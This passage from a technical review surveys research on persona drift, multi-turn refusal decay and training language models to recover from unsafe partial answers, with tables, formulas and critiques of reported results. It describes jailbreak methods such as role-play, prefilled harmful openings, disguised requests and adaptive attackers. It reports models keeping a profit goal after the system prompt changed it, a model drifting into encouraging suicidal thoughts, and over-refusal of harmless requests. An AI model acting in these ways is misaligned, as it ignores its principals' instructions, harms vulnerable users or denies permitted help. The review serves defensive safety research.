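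In another experiment, each model built up its own history by pursuing profit as an agent for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. The earlier steps were correct when the models took them, but the result still shows that a model's past behaviour can outweigh a clear instruction, which is a reason to doubt that restating a rule will always be enough.

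The near-absence of drift in unaided runs is also weak evidence that the risk per step is negligible. Ten runs of 30 steps give 300 steps per model. If the risk of drift were 1% per step, a model would still have about a 5% chance of showing none in 300 steps, so the data can't rule out a risk just below 1%.

### Drift in the model's persona

A chatbot normally presents itself as a helpful assistant, and researchers call a gradual departure from that character persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

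Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) measured the drift inside three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 characters, from lawyers to ghosts, and recorded its hidden states. They then subtracted the average hidden state for these characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A hidden state's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character.

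The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when the user was working through emotional problems or pressing the model about its own nature. Length alone can't explain the drift, since all the conversations had the same turn limit. Subject may also matter in OpenAI's example, because a long conversation with someone in distress differs from most short ones in subject as well as length.

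Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the persona's position in the model's next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. If each message shifted the persona slightly and the shifts added up, the message should predict the movement well. The persona's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, which is evidence against simple compounding. Drift could still compound more slowly through the user, whose next message depends on what the model has said.

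The researchers had the model play a character in the first turn, then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The further its first reply had drifted from the assistant persona, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The relation is only moderate because the choice of character also matters. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

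To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position $\tau$ on the axis. If $h$ is the hidden state and $v$ the direction of the axis, they replace

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

The formula changes the position $h\cdot v$ only when it falls below $\tau$, by adding back the difference. For example, if $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula raises the position to 5. Applying this at every token in some of the model's layers cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on requests that used role-play to get around refusals, with no loss on tests of general ability. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and applying the limit mitigated this. Like the probe in Any-Depth Alignment, the method needs access to hidden states.

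### What developers have measured since

After its August 2025 statement, OpenAI tested its models on long conversations based on real situations and selected because they were likely to cause failures. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports an estimate that the company's latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. OpenAI doesn't explain whether this means 95% of responses or 95% of conversations. If it means responses, and each has an independent 95% chance of being safe, only about 8% of conversations with 50 responses would have no failures.

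OpenAI's May 2026 update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those of harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

These later tests also measure a different ability, which is connecting a request that looks ordinary with earlier signs of danger in the conversation. A model can fail by ignoring the history, even if its refusals of openly harmful requests never weaken. A longer conversation can make a safe answer easier because it contains more evidence. In rare, high-risk cases, OpenAI now also has a model write short safety notes about earlier conversations, which is the opposite of clearing the history to stop errors from spreading.

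OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists manipulation better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories. One of its tests allows $n$ attempts by an attacker that adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it stays safe in all of them. The pass rate would fall as $n$ grows even if the risk per attempt stayed constant, so a fall isn't evidence that refusals are weakening.

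Most of Anthropic's published comparisons of multi-turn behaviour are between one model and the next. Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8, although its responses were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable when it was trying to reduce harm to a user. It also had fewer failed and borderline responses in new multi-turn tests on elections. Such comparisons help determine whether a new model is safer than the last, but two models with the same overall score could fail at different points in a conversation.

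Developers could measure refusal decay more directly by asking the same harmful question at turns 5, 50 and 500 of an otherwise harmless conversation. They could then repeat the test in conversations of the same length in which the model has already made a concession. The first test would show how conversation length affects refusals, and comparing it with the second would show whether one concession makes another more likely.

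## Training recovery from prepared unsafe prefixes

A model whose safety training includes only immediate refusals gets no practice in abandoning a harmful answer it has already begun. Developers can provide that practice by starting answers with prepared unsafe text and training the model to recover from there.

In supervised training, this takes only a small change to the usual objective. Let $h_{\le k}$ be the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer to request $x$, and let $y^{\text{safe}}$ be a refusal. Training then minimises

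$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^{\text{safe}} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Training uses the harmful tokens in the prefix as context and excludes them from the target, so the model learns what to write after them without learning to produce them.

### Refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues tried the simplest version of this training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They collected 256 harmful requests and paired each with a refusal from the model itself and a harmful answer from a copy without its safety training. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone, and otherwise it trained on what they call a safety recovery example, which opened with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal.

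To keep the model useful, they mixed in harmless instructions $x'$ with the original model's own responses $y'$:

$$0.2\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^{\text{safe}} \mid x, h_{\le k})\right]+0.8\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

Training took only about 160 updates, with 16 safety examples per update and ten passes through the data. The table shows the share of harmful responses when the model had to continue from a harmful beginning.

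| Harmful tokens supplied | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the harmful beginnings for this test, so the model had learned to do more than recognise the style of its own unsafe copy.

The training also helped when responses did not start from a prepared prefix. In one test, Qi and colleagues sampled responses under many sampling settings and kept the most harmful one for each request. The share of requests with a harmful response fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Unusual settings can make a model miss its standard refusal opening by chance, but a model that can recover can still refuse later in the response.

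The training made the model only slightly less useful. On a set of general instructions, a judge preferred its responses to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. In the Any-Depth Alignment comparison described earlier, this kind of training left Gemma's over-refusal roughly unchanged.

Recovery training also made refusals more durable. After further training on harmless dialogue summaries, the recovery-trained model gave harmful responses to 2.1% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the original model after the same training. Training on 100 harmful examples still raised the rate to 55.2% for the recovery-trained model and 88.9% for the original. These tests start from the request alone, so they don't show whether the model can still recover partway through an unsafe response. In the Any-Depth Alignment experiments, a Gemma model lost most of that ability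 after 50 steps of harmless training.

Qi and colleagues had to add their recovery examples to a model that had already been through safety training, because Meta had not released the safety training data. They regard this as a limitation and expect that including recovery examples from the start would work better.

### Discarding the answer and starting again

When a model refuses partway through a harmful answer, the user can still read the harmful part. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a special reset token at any point in a response and then start the answer again. The software removes everything up to and including that token before it returns the response to the user. The removed text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model produce a safer answer.

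Training has two stages and needs a safe and an unsafe response to each harmful request. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a safety classifier checks random beginnings of the unsafe response until it finds one that is already unsafe. The model then learns to output the reset token and then the safe response after that beginning. It also learns to give the safe response directly after the request.

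The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In some pairs, the preferred response starts unsafely, resets and ends safely, and the rejected one is the complete unsafe answer. In others, meant to discourage needless resets, the preferred response is safe and has no reset, and the rejected one starts safely, resets and then becomes unsafe.

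It may seem odd to label a response that contains harmful text as the better one. But the objective depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, and both responses start with the same harmful tokens:

$$\log\pi(h_{\le k},\text{reset},y^{\text{safe}}\mid x)-\log\pi(h\mid x)=\log\pi(\text{reset},y^{\text{safe}}\mid x,h_{\le k})-\log\pi(h_{>k}\mid x,h_{\le k})$$

The probability of writing the harmful beginning cancels out, so the comparison affects only what comes after it.

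Zhang, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on 12,260 pairs of ordinary responses and 1,367 safety pairs. They trained comparison models on the same data without resets. The table shows results on 1,033 harmful requests, with no harmful beginning supplied for the response.

| Training | Gemma, unsafe responses | Gemma, resets | Llama, unsafe responses | Llama, resets |
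|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, without resets | 10.8% | – | 5.2% | – |
| First stage, with resets | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Both stages, with resets | 6.1% | 60.6% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

(The paper's abstract says that Llama's rate fell from 6.1% to 1.5%, but 6.1% is Gemma's final rate.)

The first stage alone helped little because the models hardly ever reset. After the second stage, they reset far more often than necessary. Resets occurred in half of all responses, but the comparison Llama was unsafe only 5.2% of the time, so most resets probably interrupted something harmless. The training pairs meant to prevent needless resets may be part of the cause. The worse response in each of these pairs contains both a needless reset and an unsafe answer, so a model can learn to avoid it by staying safe after a reset, without resetting less often.

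Resets may not explain the whole improvement. When the researchers made the reset token much less likely during generation, Llama's rate of unsafe responses doubled to about 3%. That is still below the comparison model's 5.2%, so either the model's first attempts had also become safer or enough resets remained to lower the rate.

The benefit was larger when the models chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do. The backtracking Llama model's rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, while the comparison model's rose from 5.2% to 14.4%. With ten attempts at each request, the comparison model produced at least one unsafe response for 66% of requests and the backtracking model for 16%. Long manipulative requests unlike anything in the training data still succeeded 37% of the time with Llama and 60% with Gemma.

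On the harmful requests, resets delayed the first useful token by about a second and reduced output speed by 12%. Slightly lowering the reset token's probability removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. On a general conversation benchmark, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

#### Discarding compared with correcting in view

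When the user reads a response as the model writes it, even an immediate correction comes after some harm is done. Discarding the unsafe text could prevent nearly all of that harm, but only if the software hasn't yet shown it to the user. Because a reset can come at any token, the software would have to hold back the whole response until it ends to guarantee this. The one-second delay doesn't seem to include that wait.

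Correcting a response while leaving the earlier text visible needs no special software, but how much harm it prevents depends on when the correction comes. *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that handle both images and text, tries to make the correction early. Each training example keeps the response up to just before the first clearly risky token, adds a short statement that the model is stopping, and then continues safely.

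### Training on the worst of many states

Recovery examples place the harmful text at the beginning, but a response can also start as a refusal and turn harmful later. Lyu and colleagues trained for this case by searching over possible states. For each harmful request, they constructed 32 states in which part of a refusal, of random length, came before 50 tokens of harmful text.

They then scored each state $\tau$ by how strongly the current model favoured continuing harmfully over refusing:

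$$\Phi(\tau)=\frac{1}{m}\log\pi_\theta(\text{next } m \text{ harmful tokens}\mid\tau)\;-\;\max_{c}\frac{1}{|c|}\log\pi_\theta(c\mid\tau)$$

Here $c$ is one of four short refusal openings, and $|c|$ is its length in tokens. Suppose that in one state the geometric mean probability is 50% for the harmful tokens and 5% for the tokens of the most probable refusal opening. Then $\Phi$ is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. In another state the probabilities are 30% and 20%, so $\Phi$ is about 0.4. Training uses the first state, where $\Phi$ is higher, and teaches the model to write the full refusal from there. Since the scores come from the current model, the worst state can change as training proceeds.

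Lyu and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training and with a version of Qi and colleagues' method. All three methods used Llama-2-7B-Chat and the same 256 requests. The table shows the share of responses that failed to return to a refusal, by the length and position of the harmful text.

| Training | Position of harmful text | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
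| Ordinary refusals | Beginning | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary refusals | Later | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after harmful beginnings | Beginning | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Refusals after harmful beginnings | Later | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| Refusals from the worst state | Beginning | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| Refusals from the worst state | Later | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |

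Training on harmful beginnings only partly taught the model to recover from harmful text later in the answer. At 25 tokens, it failed almost five times as often when the harmful text came later. Some of what it learned about leaving a harmful answer was therefore general, but much of it depended on where the harmful text appeared.

Worst-state training nearly closed the gap in later positions but didn't improve recovery at the beginning. With Llama 2, the two methods differed by less than three percentage points at the beginning. With Gemma 2 9B, worst-state training was clearly worse there, with failure rates of 13.8% to 29.2%, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% for the other method. The search for the worst state can only choose among the candidate states, which are spread over the whole refusal, so few of them resemble a response that is harmful from its first word.

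Failures also increased with the length of the harmful text. Experiments in *J-Anchor* (2026) suggest that this happens because a model's internal tendency to refuse weakens faster than its recognition of harm as the supplied text grows.

The comparison probably makes Qi and colleagues' method look weaker than it is, because Lyu and colleagues always used 50 harmful tokens, whereas the original examples used from 0 to 100. The table also has no row for training on randomly chosen later positions, so we can't tell from it whether searching for the worst state works better than training on any later position.

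The measure of failure is also crude. As in the Any-Depth Alignment tests, it depends on whether a stock refusal phrase appears in the next 50 tokens, so a model that apologised and then continued the unsafe completion would pass.

The search adds computation because each example requires scoring one harmful continuation and four refusals in each of 32 states, for 160 scores in total. The researchers mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve usefulness, but they report no results for helpfulness or over-refusal, so the model may simply have become more likely to refuse.

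### Reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning

Supervised methods need examples of recovery, whereas RECAP, the reinforcement learning method from Peng and colleagues, needs only a flawed beginning and a way to score the final answer. The model has to work out how to recover on its own. This suits reasoning models, where a good recovery might be a reconsideration several sentences long.

The training set has 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, the model's reasoning starts with up to 500 words that another model wrote. This supplied reasoning leads towards helping with the harmful requests and refusing the harmless ones. The maths problems have no supplied reasoning.

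Because of the over-cautious examples, the model can't score well by distrusting everything it has written and refusing, so it has to judge whether the reasoning so far fits the request.

For each prompt, the model writes 16 attempts $o_1,\dots,o_{16}$, and each receives a score $R_i$. Let $\ell$ be the length of the supplied reasoning, or zero if there is none. Training maximises

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i(|o_i|-\ell)}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\sum_{t>\ell}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big),\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

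The advantage $A_i$ measures how much better an attempt did than the other attempts at the same prompt. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its old probability, and clipping it limits how much one round of training can change the token's probability. The sum starts after position $\ell$, so the model is not rewarded or penalized for the supplied reasoning.

Suppose that four of the 16 attempts recover and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each recovery gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training makes the recoveries more likely. If all 16 scored 0, there would be no difference between attempts to learn from, and the method discards such prompts. With pass-or-fail scores, a model that recovered in 1% of attempts would have no success in about 85% of its groups of 16, so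 it would learn slowly. Peng and colleagues mostly used graded safety scores, which can distinguish a bad attempt from a worse one. Graded scores gave better results than pass-or-fail scores on disguised harmful requests.

#### Results

The next table compares RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without flawed reasoning prefixes, for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The first four rows give the percentage of safe responses, and the last two give helpfulness on harmless requests.

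| Test | DSLlama-8B, ordinary | DSLlama-8B, RECAP | DSQwen-14B, ordinary | DSQwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same requests after flawed reasoning | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Disguised harmful requests (Fortress) | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Harmless requests (XSTest) | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
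| Harmless requests (Fortress) | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

Peng and colleagues summarise these results as average relative gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on disguised ones and 7.8% in helpfulness. The 12.3% combines the first two rows and comes almost entirely from the second. In the first row, where no reasoning was supplied, one model improved by 3% and the other not at all, since both were already close to 100%.

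The disguised requests are more informative because the model wrote all of its own reasoning for them. The average gain was about 15 percentage points. To check the automatic grading, three people rated a sample of 250 responses. They judged 92.8% of RECAP's responses safe, compared with 82.0% for ordinary training.

RECAP's improvement on over-refusal partly made up for a decline caused by ordinary reinforcement learning. DSLlama-8B scored 90.4 on XSTest before any of this training, 78.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 91.9 with RECAP. DSQwen-14B had little over-refusal to begin with, so it had less room to improve.

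The amount and kind of supplied reasoning mattered. In smaller experiments that supplied flawed reasoning only for harmful requests, the model was safest when about half of those requests included it. When all of them did, the model got no practice starting safe reasoning by itself, and its scores fell. Passages of 700 words worked less well than passages of 500. Supplying safe reasoning was worse than supplying none, apparently because the model could score well by continuing the reasoning it was given.

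The trained models' recovery didn't depend on one particular model writing the flawed text. DSQwen-7B wrote it for training and DSQwen-1.5B wrote it for testing. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, flawed reasoning from a small Llama model worked about as well as DSQwen-7B's. When testers returned DSLlama-8B to the same flawed reasoning twice more, the RECAP-trained version's safety score fell only from 98.7% to 97.4%, while the ordinary model's fell from 79.2% to 69.7%.

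RECAP needs no extra stage of training, but reinforcement learning requires a lot of computing power. Training used 32 high-end graphics processors for the 8-billion-parameter model and 64 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Peng and colleagues report that RECAP models write about as much as ordinary ones. This is true across all their tests combined, where long maths solutions dominate, but on direct harmful requests DSQwen-14B's output was about 50% longer with RECAP, at 554 tokens instead of 371.

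They also compared RECAP with backtracking on DSLlama-8B. After flawed reasoning, the backtracking model was safe 67.5% of the time, less often than even the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the backtracking model was trained with supervised and preference training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reset token from the effect of reinforcement learning.

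### When prepared states differ from the model's own

All these methods teach recovery from states that somebody chose, and a model that deviates by itself may end up somewhere else. Suppose that the prepared states resemble 40% of the unsafe states a model actually reaches. If it recovers from 95% of those and 20% of the rest, its overall recovery rate is

$$0.4\times 0.95+0.6\times 0.20=0.50$$

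A test that used the same kind of prepared state would report 95%.

Backtracking provides direct evidence of such a gap. After the first stage of training, Llama reset 66.7% of the time when testers supplied the opening of a compliant answer. When it wrote its own responses, it reset only 0.2% of the time, although 4.8% of those responses were unsafe, so it caught at most about one in 25 unsafe answers. The second stage largely fixed this, so the gap isn't inevitable, but testing only with supplied openings would have made the first stage look much more successful than it was.

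The way researchers select prepared states may widen the gap. In both backtracking and RECAP, a classifier helps pick text that is clearly unsafe. Spontaneous deviations can start more gently, as when s1.1-7B supposed that a would-be thief might be a security professional. A classifier might well label that sentence safe, so training would contain no example of retracting it. Filtering for obvious harm gives a clean training signal, but it leaves out the borderline states where a correction would help most.

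There is also evidence that recovery transfers to text the models write themselves. Models trained to recover improved greatly in three tests that let them write their own text: Qi and colleagues' unusual sampling settings, backtracking's randomly sampled responses, and RECAP's disguised requests. These tests measure only the final outcome, so the models may have deviated less often, recovered more often, or both. On one set of disguised requests, RECAP's models reconsidered their reasoning in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training, which suggests that recovery accounts for some of the improvement.

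When the researchers supplied flawed reasoning, 69% of the first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's own text. So RECAP's models had learned to do more than reconsider at the point where the supplied reasoning ends.

The safety tests for all four methods cover only single responses, not a concession made 20 turns earlier or an agent's half-finished task, where the unsafe state includes tool results and actions that have already taken effect. Preparing realistic examples of those states would be much harder than cutting off a harmful answer after 50 tokens.

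Training also changes which unsafe states a model reaches. As the model learns to avoid or leave the prepared states, a growing share of its remaining failures will start from other states. Worst-state training adapts by choosing again from its candidate states, but the harmful text in those candidates stays the same. RECAP uses flawed reasoning that doesn't change during training, whereas *Self-ReSET* (2026) collects unsafe reasoning from the model as it trains.

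## Training on the unsafe states a model reaches by itself

A developer who prepares unsafe prefixes has to guess where the model will go wrong. The developer can instead let the model run, see where it goes wrong, and train it from those states. The training states then match the model's real failures, but someone or something still has to supply the right next step in each one. If the model rarely fails, this method yields few training states.

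### DAgger

The classic method of this kind is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues tested on a driving game, a platform game and handwriting recognition. It works in rounds:

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, let the expert choose the action a share $\beta_i$ of the time, and let the learner $\hat\pi_i$ choose it otherwise.
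3. Run this mixture for $T$ steps, usually several times, and record every state it visits.
4. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
5. Add these pairs of states and actions to $\mathcal{D}$, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, to predict the expert's action on all of $\mathcal{D}$.
7. After $N$ rounds, return whichever policy does best in validation.

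In the first round, $\beta_1$ is usually 1, so the expert chooses every action and the result is ordinary behaviour cloning. Ross and colleagues found that setting $\beta_i$ to 0 in all later rounds often works best. The learner then chooses every action, and the expert only labels each state with the action it would have taken.

The second round for the program that kept leaving the road would include frames near the edge, paired with the steering that leads back to the middle. The equivalent for a language model is a half-written harmful answer followed by a sentence that abandons it. The learner's own mistakes serve only as context, like the harmful tokens in Qi and colleagues' recovery examples.

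#### Why the error grows linearly

Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the rate at which a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert on the states from round $i$. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average rate for the single policy that does best over all $N$ rounds together:

$$\varepsilon_N=\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)$$

No learner can know in advance which policy that will be. But a learner that always retrains on everything it has seen so far does almost as well on average, with an excess $\gamma_N$ that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. Since the best of the $N$ trained policies can't be worse than their average,

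$$\min_i \ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$$

After the first round, the states in round $i$ are the ones that $\hat\pi_i$ reaches when it acts alone. So at least one policy has an error rate near $\varepsilon_N$ in its own states, which is the rate that the earlier $uT\varepsilon$ bound requires. If $N$ is roughly proportional to $uT$, the excess adds only a constant to the total cost:

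$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

Linear growth therefore depends on several conditions. The recoverability $u$ must not grow with the length of the task, as it does when mistakes are permanent. The expert must also choose suitable actions in states it would never have reached by itself. And $\varepsilon_N$ must be small, which means that one policy has to match the expert in the states visited across all rounds, including the strange ones from early rounds.

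The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and requires a number of rounds on the order of $uT$, which is 20,000 for a 2,000-token response and a $u$ of 10. With only a few runs per round, the requirement rises to the order of $u^2T^2$, or 400 million. The added constant could also matter for rare harms. In the earlier example, a model that recovered within ten tokens produced only 0.2 off-course tokens per response, so an extra constant of 1 would be five times that number. The theorem supports collecting the learner's own states, but it doesn't guarantee that any language model is safe.

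### Restarting from the model's own unsafe reasoning

For refusals, a human expert would have to write the right continuations for thousands of unsafe states, then write new ones each round as the states changed. *Self-ReSET* avoids this by scoring outcomes.

While the model trains, a separate guard model reads its reasoning and labels each token by whether the text so far is safe. If two tokens in a row get an unsafe label, the software cuts the reasoning at the first of them and stores the request and the unsafe prefix in a buffer. The buffer holds 256 entries, and new ones replace the oldest. Training draws its starting points from the buffer and uses ordinary requests only when the buffer is empty.

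From each starting point, the model writes 16 continuations. A continuation scores 1 if its final answer is safe and, when the request is harmless, not a refusal. Otherwise it scores 0. Training then makes the continuations that scored 1 more likely, as RECAP does.

Like DAgger, *Self-ReSET* covers states that the current model reaches, but no expert shows the model what to do there. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that state, whereas a DAgger expert could have labelled it immediately. *Self-ReSET* also discards old states because they come from an outdated version of the model, while DAgger keeps them to stop a later policy from fixing one mistake by bringing back another. The guard doesn't check continuations that started from the buffer, so a relapse after a recovery never becomes a training state.

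#### Results

The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests, and the last shows the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training | Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | Direct requests (StrongReject) | Direct requests (HarmBench) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
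| None | 48.1 | 40.1 | 23.4 | 91.2 |
| Supervised, on safe reasoning | 75.0 | 98.1 | 92.4 | 73.6 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 70.5 | 95.6 | 86.1 | 95.2 |
| RECAP | 74.9 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 94.0 |
| Restarts from the model's own unsafe prefixes | 91.3 | 97.5 | 85.1 | 96.4 |

The improvement on disguised requests is too large to be noise. On direct requests, the method came second on StrongReject but last of the four trained versions on HarmBench, about a point below plain reinforcement learning. It may do less well on direct requests because starting from the buffer so often leaves less practice at beginning a response safely. Peng and colleagues found a similar drawback when every harmful request in training came with flawed reasoning.

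Over-refusal did not get worse in this model. The model with supervised training did best on direct requests but refused more than a quarter of harmless requests. In Qwen3-8B, the share of harmless requests answered fell slightly with *Self-ReSET*, from 98.8% to 96.4%.

The comparison with RECAP probably overstates the newer method's advantage. RECAP's code was not public, so the researchers wrote their own version and used the same pass-or-fail score instead of the graded scores that had worked better for Peng and colleagues. The advantage also depended on the model. It was 15 points in Qwen3-8B but less than two in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

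#### Recovery from deeper and subtler states

The researchers also had each version continue from unsafe reasoning of different lengths. The 7B model recovered 74.8% of the time after 50 tokens and 39.7% after a complete unsafe trace. RECAP's rate fell from 38.9% to 14.5%. Qwen3-8B's rate fell much less, from 87.7% to 81.1%. The paper describes recovery as stable across depths, which is fair for Qwen3-8B but not for the 7B model.

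All the 7B percentages in this test are multiples of 1/131. The different versions therefore seem to have continued the same 131 traces, which probably came from the model before training. If so, the test doesn't measure recovery from the failures that remain after training, which may be harder to recover from.

A further test used reasoning in which a harmful purpose enters gradually and each step looks innocent, which is the case most like a small concession that grows. With the method, the 7B model recovered in 23.5% of these cases and the Llama model in 37%. Without training, neither ever recovered, and with RECAP they recovered in 2% and 10.5%. The method helped a great deal, but most of these cases still ended unsafely.

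One published example shows the behaviour the training is meant to produce. A trained model received a request, presented as a puzzle, for a way to cheat a breath test. It wrote that the request was concerning, then that the user might be a student, and then that the question looked like a trick, and it declined. The suggestion about a student resembles the one s1.1-7B made about a security professional, but this model retracted it.

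### On-policy distillation

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which sentence led to it. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. The student model writes a response $y$, and a teacher model computes which token it would have chosen at each point in that response. Training then reduces the difference between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

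This is close to DAgger with $\beta_i=0$. The teacher acts as the expert, and it gives a probability for every possible token instead of a single action. In the earlier chess comparison, the grandmaster now comments on each move in the novice's own games.

In safety training, the teacher is often a copy of the student with extra instructions in its prompt. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher an instruction that encouraged refusal for harmful requests and one that encouraged help for harmless requests. The student receives neither instruction, so it has to learn the behaviour itself. *PolicyAlign* (2026) similarly gives the teacher a written safety policy.

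An instruction is useful only if it changes what the teacher does, so Fu and colleagues measured how often each of 30 candidate instructions turned an unsafe response into a safe one. They then trained three models, using three instructions whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78% for each. In every model, instructions that worked better on the teacher produced safer students.

They compared the method with supervised training on safe responses that the model had written under a similar instruction. Across five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, distillation scored 4.0 points higher on a combined measure of harmful responses and over-refusal, and 3.0 points higher on reasoning tests. The safety gain was 8.9 points in one of the smallest models, but 0.3 in Qwen3-8B. Over-refusal fell on average, but Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of one set of harmless requests, up from 7.6%.

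The distilled models were also better at turning away from an unsafe opening that a tester had supplied. After distillation, such openings led to harm 3.6% of the time in the smallest DeepSeek model, compared with 14.3% after supervised training, and never in two Qwen models. But distillation did worse than supervised training in three of the five models against an automated attacker that revised its request after each reply.

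#### Does it matter whose text the teacher scores?

The comparison by Fu and colleagues changes two things at once. The distilled student trains on states it reaches itself, and it also gets a full set of probabilities at each token, while the supervised student gets only one correct answer. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the effects of these two changes.

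Shang and colleagues used a small teacher model whose developers had built safety into pretraining by rewriting unsafe web pages as safe text, refusals and educational articles. Such models still refuse harmful requests unusually well after further training. To test whether distillation passes this durability on to a student, they distilled the teacher into SmolLM2-1.7B, trained the student on harmless maths problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests before and after the maths training.

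| Safety training of SmolLM2-1.7B | Harmful responses before maths training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Distillation on the student's text, from a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Distillation on the student's text, from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The rate rose by 5.0 points with on-policy distillation from the safety-pretrained teacher and by 11.6 points with ordinary safety training. The second and fourth rows have the same teacher and student, and both looked almost perfectly safe at first, but only the student trained on its own text stayed fairly safe. This is good evidence that the choice of states matters, although the two versions also used opposite directions of KL divergence, which could account for some of the gap.

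The benefit weakened in larger students from another model family. After the maths training, a student with 3 billion parameters complied with 11.6% of harmful requests, versus 18.7% for its ordinarily trained counterpart. When at least a fifth of the later training data was harmful, the advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared even in the small student. All these tests start from the request alone, so they don't measure recovery partway through an answer.

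### Does the teacher's signal fade late in a response?

DAgger requires an expert that can provide correct actions even after the learner has made mistakes. A teacher model may fail to do this, because it is conditioned on the same unsafe text and may continue it.

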